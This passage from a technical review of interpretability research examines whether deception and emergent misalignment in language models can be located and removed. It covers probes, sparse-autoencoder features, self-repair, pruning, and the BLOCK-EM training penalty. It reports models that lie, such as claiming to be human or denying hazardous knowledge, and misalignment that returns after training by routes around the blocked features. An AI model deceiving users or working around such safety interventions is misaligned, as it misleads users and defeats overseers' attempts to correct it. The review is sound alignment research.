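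For each setting, Luikham subtracted the average activation on honest responses from the average on deceptive ones. The resulting directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine of about 0.01, so the overlap is much greater than chance. It is still far from complete, since at a cosine of 0.52 only about 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

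Luikham then steered the model with directions from each setting. A language model scored the responses for deception from 0 to 100.

| Prompts | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

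Six random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects. Steering therefore transfers between the settings, which gives some hope that studying instructed lies can help us understand real deception. The evidence on spontaneous fabrication is limited because the model rarely fabricated without instruction. Random steering made 35% of the few responses that counted as fabrication honest, compared with 97% for the instructed direction.

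Probes detected deception best on the tokens of the response, but the last token of the prompt, just before the response begins, gave better steering directions, and the directions in the table come from there. A probe for spontaneous deception classified 93% of examples correctly on response tokens but only 53%, barely above chance, at the last prompt token. When Luikham instead subtracted a direction computed from spontaneous responses, omission rose slightly, from 49.7 to 55.2, and the text became less coherent.

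At the last prompt token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were also nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.01. If the same is true in the slightly earlier layers that Luikham steered, two nearly unrelated directions can each suppress the same behaviour. That would be consistent with either several mechanisms for deception or a single mechanism that responds to several inputs.

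### Dense activations and sparse features

In one layer of Gemma-2-27B, the lie detectors in *Beyond Liars' Bench* did no better on sparse-autoencoder features than on the original (dense) activations. If the autoencoder had gathered a scattered signal into a few features, lies should have been easier to detect from the features. The researchers trained ordinary probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. To estimate how much information was available, they also trained a separate probe within each test set, using activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?" The table gives AUROC for dense activations first and sparse features second.

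| Lie in the test set | Ordinary probe | Probe trained within the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

The ordinary probes performed so close to chance on most of the lies that they could hardly have revealed a gain from sparse features. The probes trained within each test set show no clear gain either, and the researchers report no significance tests. The result also doesn't show how many features are relevant, because a linear probe can combine weak evidence from thousands of features as easily as strong evidence from five.

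Scores well below 0.5 mean that a probe tends to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In a second model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, most probes scored below 0.2 on denials of hazardous knowledge. The researchers suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to simple fabrications. The probes may instead have learned some other property that reverses between the datasets. Either way, a direction that detects one kind of lie can give reversed results for another, and an edit based on it might not reduce both.

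### One concept, many features

Even if a model represents deception compactly, a large dictionary may split the concept over several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. A deception feature could similarly split into features for bluffing, flattery and false excuses. Anyone trying to remove deception by ablation would then have to find them all, and their number would depend on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

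Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, is harder to notice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why training encourages it. Suppose a model represents lying with a direction $w_1$ and, only when the lie is about its own identity, represents that topic with a direction $w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation is $w_1$ for an ordinary lie, which has probability $p$, $w_1 + w_2$ for a lie about identity, which has probability $q$, and zero otherwise.

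A dictionary with the features $w_1$ and $w_2$ reproduces every activation perfectly. So does a dictionary with the features $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$, which needs only the combined feature for a lie about identity. Their average sparsity penalties, leaving out the constant $\lambda$, are

$$p + 2q \quad \text{and} \quad p + \sqrt{2}\,q.$$

The second is smaller, so training favours the dictionary in which the lying feature stays off during lies about identity. Zeroing that feature would leave those lies untouched. Zeroing the combined feature would stop them but also delete the information about identity. Deception would look distributed and entangled, even though the model used a single, separate direction for it. In this example, projecting $w_1$ out of the activation would remove lying in both cases and preserve the information about the topic.

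The survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Researchers usually measure absorption with a spelling task, described in *Tree SAE* (2026). They find the features that best indicate a word's first letter, then count how often those features stay off on words that begin with that letter. The rate for a concept like deception could be quite different. *C²R* (2026) proposes an extra training penalty to reduce both splitting and absorption.

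These effects make the number of ablated features weaker evidence about the model's structure. Kapelko's program could delete 50 features per cycle and still leave specific features that carry the same direction. Deception might then survive the ablation because of how the autoencoder split it across features.

### What editing facts revealed about location

The idea that one should find where a model stores something before editing it comes largely from research on facts. One influential editing method, ROME, replaces a fact by changing a single weight matrix in an MLP block. Its developers chose the layer with the help of causal tracing. In one example, they ran the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saved its activations. They then added random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, they copied saved activations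 back into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the probability returned. On average, the MLP blocks in early and middle layers had the largest effect. Kapelko relied on similar work when choosing layers 2 and 3.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and used ROME to insert a false version of each at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

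Hase and colleagues found that the editing method ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation in success for causal tracing to explain. They therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others have added to the residual stream.

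Later work partly restored the case for localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) finds that the method of localisation matters. When researchers trained only the components that look up a fact, the edits held up better under different question formats and under attempts to teach the model the fact again. Location may therefore matter more for how long an edit lasts than for whether it works at first.

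Hase and colleagues studied only short factual prompts, but deception also depends on instructions, motives and what the model knows. Luikham's finding that detection and steering work best at different tokens suggests that part of Hase and colleagues' result also applies to behaviour. But ROME writes new information into a layer, which can override a fact stored elsewhere. Ablation only removes what a component contributes, so it has no effect on behaviour that doesn't depend on that component. Finding the right location should therefore matter more for removing deception than it did for rewriting facts.

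## How an ablated model compensates without any training

Even an ablation in the right place can have little effect, because later parts of the model may make up for what is missing. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction, and doesn't change the weights. Kapelko cites research on self-repair when introducing functional regeneration, but the deception score in Kapelko's experiment recovered during retraining, which does change the weights.

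### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. Just before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. McGrath and colleagues used two methods to measure how much each layer influences the logit of the model's preferred token.

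A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit. Researchers can measure it by applying the model's final conversion step to that output alone. The total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer by replacing its output with its outputs from 15 other prompts. This removes the information about the current prompt but keeps the activations fairly typical.

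"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In one example, after the attention in layer 18 was ablated, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. An earlier study had attributed self-repair to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

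The MLP blocks compensated differently. Some late blocks normally lower the logit of the preferred token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. Part of the logit can therefore recover without any component taking over the ablated layer's function.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there adds 1.0 to the logit, ablating it lowers the logit by only about 0.3. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

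### Partial and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is the self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete. The amount also varied enormously between tokens, and sometimes the model overcorrected, so that the correct token's logit was higher after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

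Some of it comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. For a head with no components after it, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

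If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale has offset more than a third of the 0.5 loss, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they consider this figure rough. Replacing a head's output with zeros distorts the scale more than replacing it with output from another prompt. Zeroing a sparse-autoencoder feature also removes a vector from the activation, so it may change the scale in the same way.

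Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this anti-erasure, and a few neurons can account for much of it. For one head in Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Deleting a short, fixed list of neurons as well would therefore probably not prevent this kind of repair.

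A model can also compensate for an ablation when attention heads that normally suppress an answer stop doing so. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name. After the researchers ablated the heads that mainly supply the name, two heads that normally suppress it accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads, known as backups, worked by a different mechanism.

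### Backups that look irrelevant

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for such backups systematically. Their main example is the same name task in GPT-2 Small, where three heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. Ablating all three lowered the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads nearly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups at their intact-model outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had kept it from falling further.

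Testing components one at a time can miss a backup altogether. Suppose a model's score for an answer is

$$10\,\big[\,q + 0.8\,(1-q)\,b\,\big],$$

where $q$ is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is not, and $b$ does the same for the backup. A third component has no influence on the score.

| Components removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Main | 8 |
| Backup | 10 |
| Unrelated | 10 |
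| Main and backup | 0 |
| Main and unrelated | 8 |

Removing only the backup or only the unrelated component leaves the score unchanged, so both seem to do nothing. Removing only the main component lowers the score by just 2 points, but then removing the backup lowers it by another 8, to zero. Removing the unrelated component still has no effect once the main component is gone. In the intact model, the gradient with respect to $b$ is $8(1-q)$, which is zero as long as the main component is present, so gradient-based attribution would also miss the backup. Gong and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can be insufficient to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

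Their method, conditional co-ablation, follows from the bottom half of the table. They ablate each candidate once with the main components present and once with them removed, then rank the candidates by how much larger the effect is in the second case. On the name task, this separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating heads singly. The AUROC was only 0.40 when they instead first removed three other heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, so the backups compensate for the main heads specifically. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983, which rules out changes of scale as the source of the signal.

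The backups contributed a little even in the intact model. A simple search for heads that are active together with the main ones did nearly as well, at 0.93. Across twelve further tests on different mechanisms, the growth in a component's effect correlated only weakly with its measured role in repair (average rank correlation 0.12). The method also needs a correct set of main components to start from.

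Huan and colleagues' greedy search also tested attention heads in combination, so some of the 12 heads responsible for lying on request may be backups that matter little in the intact model. DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly tuned deception features one at a time in the party game, and backups can hide a feature's effect in that kind of test.

### Taking over or ceasing to oppose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most compensation is simpler than a backup component switching on when another fails. The paper studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. This task tests accuracy rather than deception, but it is closer to the subject of this report than a test about names. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict.

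Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it. At a setting of $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about the answer, and at −1 it has the value it would take for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. For each later component $r$, they measured the contribution $E_r$ to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

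Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, of which 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning that the component helped more as the core's signal weakened. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. The fitted lines also predicted the results at settings left out of the fit, typically to within 9% of each direction's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for single heads.

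Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components oppose the core all the time, and that ablating the core merely releases their opposition. The straight lines only partly support this. They are evidence against a component that stays off until the loss passes some threshold, but a backup that takes over in proportion to the loss would also produce a straight line. The better evidence is that components such as the Gemma neuron push against the correct verdict in the intact model. Both kinds of compensation may well exist, since the backup heads in GPT-2 Small already made a small positive contribution before ablation.

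Layers also commonly oppose each other in ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their outputs. This pattern develops during pretraining. When they removed a layer's output before it reached the next layer, some of the next layers partly restored it by adding a vector in the same direction. The effect was strongest in earlier layers.

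This could affect which features to ablate. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce several candidate features and that the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer may find a deception feature that the next layer would have cancelled anyway, and ablating it would change little. They did not test this explanation directly. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, so DistilGPT-2 may not have it either.

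### What this predicts for deception features

Most of this evidence concerns facts, names and the next token. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect. Cui and colleagues produced a recovery, mainly through the reconstruction error, which shows that a route around suppressed features can exist. An ablated model will not necessarily use that route without help.

If deception features behave like heads and layers, ablating one will usually reduce deception by less than the feature contributes. Ablating a feature that adds 1.0 to the logit of a false answer might lower that logit by only 0.3, which may be too little to change the answer. Several features could therefore each look irrelevant when ablated alone, even if ablating them together would stop the lie. In the name task, ablating the main heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the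 sum of their individual effects. Compensation may also help explain why Farrell and colleagues had to clamp features to large negative values.

Self-repair cannot explain a recovery that appears only after retraining. Self-repair is complete by the end of the first forward pass after the ablation, and repeating the same prompt on the same model gives the same activations. Any measurement taken straight after an ablation therefore already includes its effect. Kapelko's deception score was low at that point and rose over the following epochs of retraining, so the rise required a change in the weights.

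The experiment doesn't rule out self-repair, either. The score covers only the MLP blocks of layers 2 and 3, so it would miss compensation in later layers. If later layers did compensate, other components would already carry some of the behaviour when retraining began, and retraining might only need to strengthen them. Self-repair could then make relearning faster without causing it. Separating self-repair from relearning would require counting false answers immediately after the ablation, once with the later layers allowed to change and once with them fixed at their pre-ablation outputs, and then counting again after retraining.

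## Retraining after neurons are pruned or features are blocked

Like Kapelko's experiment, two others combine an intervention on a model's components with further training. Both measure the model's behaviour rather than its feature activations. Lo and colleagues deleted neurons associated with a concept, then retrained the model on a task that needs the concept. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, instead penalised a model during training whenever it strengthened features linked to emergent misalignment. The behaviour came back in both experiments, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested several explanations for its return.

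### Pruning half the neurons

Lo and colleagues trained three small models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2) for three epochs to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. To find the neurons for place names, they ranked each model's neurons by the size of the difference between their average activation on place names and on other words. They then pruned the top half of the ranking by setting those neurons' weights to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

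They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the real names that the model finds). A perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, neurons most tied to place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
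| DistilGPT-2, neurons most tied to place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT-2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The original training took only three epochs, so relearning the task was not clearly faster than learning it the first time.

In DistilGPT-2, the model that Kapelko used, pruning the neurons most tied to place names lowered F1 by 11%, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it by 51%. Lo and colleagues write that this matches their expectations, because random neurons are unlikely to capture coherent concepts. But if the top-ranked neurons were the ones the model most depends on, removing them should have done more damage than removing random ones. The ranking measures how differently a neuron responds to place names, and many of the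 neurons that rank highly may do little for the task.

The depth of the pruned neurons may explain the difference. Layer 0 appears to be the word vectors that enter the first layer, and every later layer depends on it. In DistilGPT-2, layer 0 contains at most about 1% of the top-ranked neurons, so targeted pruning removed less than 4% of the layer, while random pruning removed about half. In DistilBERT, it contains about 12% of the top-ranked neurons, and pruning them removed roughly 43% of the layer. DistilBERT may therefore have collapsed because its input was damaged rather than because it lost a concept. A random control on DistilBERT would have tested this, but Lo and colleagues ran that control only on DistilGPT-2.

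The damage to DistilBERT also extended beyond place names. In one run, pruning the neurons most tied to place names reduced F1 for place names from 0.959 to 0.049, and F1 for all names fell to 0.028. When Lo and colleagues instead pruned the neurons most tied to people's names, F1 for all names fell to 0.037. Both deletions seem to have broken the labelling task as a whole. If so, the recovery shows that the remaining half of the network can learn to label names from about 15,000 labelled sentences, which is a weaker result than the recovery of one deleted concept.

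### Where place names reappeared

After retraining, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again to see which now responded most to place names. In the original DistilBERT, the last layer had the largest share of top-ranked neurons, at 22%. After pruning and retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20%. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved from later layers to earlier ones.

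One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded to a mixture of words that included "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". By the eighth epoch, they again included "Bronze", along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Another neuron went from surnames such as Wilcox and Navarro to words like Congo, Delhi and Hague. The pruned concept seems to have moved partly into neurons that already responded to something similar, and some of these neurons kept part of their old role. If deception features behave the same way, the components that take over after an ablation will also serve other functions, and a second ablation will do more damage to other functions than the first.

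There is less evidence for a general rule. Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between a neuron's old concept and its new one is unclear. In DistilGPT-2, most neurons responded to similar words before and after retraining, whether or not they had taken on place names, so this similarity does not identify the neurons that relearned the concept.

The direction of the move is also uncertain outside DistilBERT. Lo and colleagues report the distribution of top-ranked neurons in the original DistilGPT-2 twice, with 26% of them in the last layer in one version and 7% in the other. The "before" figures in each version closely resemble the "after" figures in the other, so one pair of columns may be swapped. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2% after retraining. The ranking is also relative, so some neurons always come top, even in a model that hardly represents places.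 It can show where the concept is strongest, but not how much of it has returned.

### Choosing twenty features to block

BLOCK-EM is a method for preventing a behaviour rather than removing one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that gave no misaligned answers on their test, and trained it on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. Afterwards, about 40% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They wanted the model to learn the bad financial advice without becoming misaligned on other topics.

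They used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on the output of layer 20 of 32, and selected features in three stages:

1. They ran the original model and the misaligned model on 44 prompts and measured how much each feature's average activation had changed. They kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They steered with each of these features at a fixed strength. One test was whether the feature could induce misalignment in the original model, and the other was whether steering the opposite way could repair the misaligned model. They kept the best 40 from each group.
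3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining feature and recorded its effect at the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. From the features that could both induce and repair misalignment, they chose the 20 that were best at repairing it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* independently supports the requirement to pass both tests in the second and third stages. It reports that steering against the features that most strongly induced misalignment in a Qwen model and in Gemma 2 did not suppress it in misaligned models. The study also supports including features whose activity had fallen. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a weakened feature labelled "Assistant role-claims" lowered the misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%.

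### The one-sided penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained the original model again on the bad advice, with a frozen copy of the original running alongside it. Let $f_i$ be the activation of feature $i$ in the model under training and $f_i^{\mathrm{base}}$ its activation in the frozen copy on the same text. The penalty is

$$L_{\mathrm{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_i - f_i^{\mathrm{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_i^{\mathrm{base}} - f_i\big)^2\right],$$

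where $K^+$ contains the chosen features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall. The average runs over the tokens of the training answers. Training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{block}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the bad advice and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 2 in the frozen copy. It adds 9 to the penalty if its activation rises to 5 in the model under training, and nothing if the activation stays at 2 or falls to 1. The feature can therefore stay as active as it was in the original model, and the penalty applies only to changes in the direction associated with misalignment.

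With $\lambda$ at 1,000, misalignment after one epoch fell from 40% to 21% on 29 prompts that were not used to choose the features. At 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a better result. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty.

The same 20 features also worked for other training data, including bad legal advice and insecure code. With $\lambda$ at 13,000, emergent misalignment fell by 93% on average across six domains. Compared with training without the penalty, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave the bad advice they were trained to give about 4% less often. The features therefore seem to affect the wider misalignment more than any one subject.

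Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. As in ablation studies, random features are a weak control because many of them may stay inactive in both models and add nothing to the penalty. Two other comparisons are more informative. Blocking the 20 features whose activation had changed most, without testing them by steering, reduced misalignment only partly. Blocking the right 20 features but shuffling which were kept from rising and which from falling also worked much less well. The benefit therefore depends on the features' causal role and on the direction of the constraint.

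As Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of blocked features from 1 to 20, misalignment fell sharply at around 13. Blocking only the three features added just before that point had little effect, so the drop came from blocking enough features together. The mechanism is still compact relative to the dictionary's 131,000 features.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

When training continued beyond one epoch, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model they examined most closely for two epochs with $\lambda$ at 3,000, and about 32% of its answers were misaligned. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again on the training text, and the misalignment must have returned some other way.

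Longer training encourages emergent misalignment in unconstrained models too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, saving checkpoints of the open models during training. In runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without misalignment had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level at step 8 of 40 and became misaligned only afterwards. The later epochs of BLOCK-EM may therefore add little to task learning while still pushing the model towards misalignment, and a developer could avoid part of the problem by stopping early. However, the timing may differ for bad advice, since Schreiber and Goldstein found task learning and misalignment harder to separate with medical data.

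Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations for the return, which could all be true at once.

**The features may have drifted.** The sparse autoencoder stays fixed while the model changes, so a feature that promoted misalignment at the start of training might do something else by the end. The penalty would then apply to the wrong features. Kapelko's failed attempt to block the same feature numbers in every cycle may be a sign of such drift.

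Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this unlikely to be the main cause, because they found that the autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20 well after the longer training. They also cite *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), which found that autoencoders trained on one of these versions worked well on the other for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not for the first release of Gemma 2B.

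Good reconstruction is weak evidence on this point, because it shows only that the dictionary as a whole can still describe the activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders trained on base models to the matching chat models, and the reconstructions were only about 7–9% worse. But on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They also listed the 64 features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones in each version of Gemma-2-2B, and the two lists shared only five features.

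*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 1B. After the model was trained on a reasoning task, its raw activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original model's, but its feature activations had a similarity of only 0.557. A small change in the activations can evidently switch many features on or off.

These two studies show that features start to activate in different contexts, which is not quite the same as a change in what they do when active. A more direct test would steer the re-emerged model with the original 20 features and see whether they still repair it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not run this test. They compared the original features with newly found ones, but reused the original features' scores from the selection stage, so drift remains possible.

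**Later layers bypassed the block.** The penalty applies at layer 20, so it affects only the weights up to that layer. Layers 21 to 32 learn from the bad advice alone, so they might learn to produce misaligned answers even when the blocked features look normal.

To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer training with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Misalignment still returned, so it does not require changes in those layers. They then used activation patching on the model in which misalignment had re-emerged. At every token of an answer, they replaced its layer 20 activation with the one the original model computed for the same text. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 still had their altered weights, but could not produce misalignment without the signal from layer 20.

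In a second patching test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced activations only on the prompt tokens, one layer at a time. Patching layers before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching later ones, which they describe as weak but consistent evidence that earlier layers are responsible. Together, the tests make a bypass in later layers unlikely to be the main cause, though one could still contribute when those layers are free to change.

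**The blocked set may have been incomplete.** Layer 20 may have other directions that lead to misalignment, outside the 20 chosen features, and earlier layers could learn to send the same signal through those. Ustaomeroglu and Qu favour this explanation. The patching results fit both this explanation and drifting features equally well, because the signal passes through layer 20 in either case.

They ran the three-stage selection again, this time comparing the re-emerged model with the original, and found a new set of 20 features that could also steer misalignment. Each feature's score is the percentage points of misalignment it can induce in one model plus the percentage points it can remove from the other. The new features had an average score of 14, compared with 24 for the first set. The re-emerged model therefore had other usable features, though they were less powerful. This result doesn't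 fully exclude drift, because a function that had moved from old features to new ones would produce the same pattern.

Finally, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer training with newly found features added to the blocked set. Misalignment was lower at every strength of the penalty and throughout training. But the expanded set contained 100 features, compared with 20 in the original. In their other experiments, blocking more features generally reduced misalignment, and the source of the features made little difference when the sets were the same size. The improvement may therefore come from blocking more features rather than from finding the route that the model had learned to use. A fair comparison would block 100 features chosen from the first misaligned model alone.

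Incomplete coverage is still the best supported of the three explanations, but the evidence against a bypass is much stronger than the evidence against drift.

### Constraining directions instead of features

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried to stop emergent misalignment by projecting directions for unwanted concepts out of the activations while the model trained. This reduced misaligned answers tenfold without harming performance on the training task. The method is closer to an ablation than BLOCK-EM is, because projection removes each direction completely, including whatever the original model used it for.

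Blocking directions during training can also prevent a model from learning the intended task. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a small group of directions in Qwen2.5-14B that separates reckless speakers from cautious ones. Projecting them out throughout training lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the wider misalignment may have been absent partly because the training had so little effect. BLOCK-EM passed a harder test, since its models still learned to give bad advice.

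Nadaf also tried three weight edits after training to remove the tendency, but all of them failed. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the signal formed again inside the directions that the edit had cleared. In BLOCK-EM, by contrast, the blocked features stayed suppressed and the misalignment returned through other components. The return of an unwanted behaviour alone therefore does not show whether it came back through the components that researchers targeted or through different ones.

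A constraint can also backfire, as it did when Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from a misalignment direction during training. They suggest that training compensated by pushing the model further along that direction. BLOCK-EM may avoid this because its penalty raises the loss whenever training moves a blocked feature the wrong way.

### How this bears on Kapelko's experiment

BLOCK-EM illustrates why recovery after retraining, the basis of Kapelko's conclusion, is weak evidence that a behaviour was distributed from the start. Constraining 20 features prevented most of the misalignment in the first epoch, so the behaviour initially depended on a fairly small part of the model. It still returned after enough training.

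Both experiments support a more modest reading of Kapelko's result, that models can learn to do without a particular set of components, and their measurements are better. Lo and colleagues scored the model's labels, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu graded its answers to prompts not used to choose features. The training data in BLOCK-EM also contained no examples of the wider misalignment, so the model had to generalise from bad advice about one subject, whereas Kapelko trained the model directly on deceptive statements.

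Even so, BLOCK-EM does not test deletion, because a blocked feature stays in the model with all its original functions and can still move in the permitted direction. The original model also had no emergent misalignment to remove, so the misalignment in the later epochs was a delayed first appearance rather than relearning. A closer match to Kapelko's question would start with a model that already misbehaves, as studies of behaviour trained out of the weights do, and delete features from it before retraining. Deletion could be easier or harder to reverse than blocking, since it removes the original route to the behaviour entirely but may leave intact other components that already supported it.

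Emergent misalignment also differs from deception. The two can appear together. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, misaligned answers rose by 23 percentage points on a deception test and by 13 points on their general test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's evaluation includes prompts about factual deception, but their misalignment rate combines these with prompts about power-seeking and illegal acts, so it does not show how much deception the penalty prevented.

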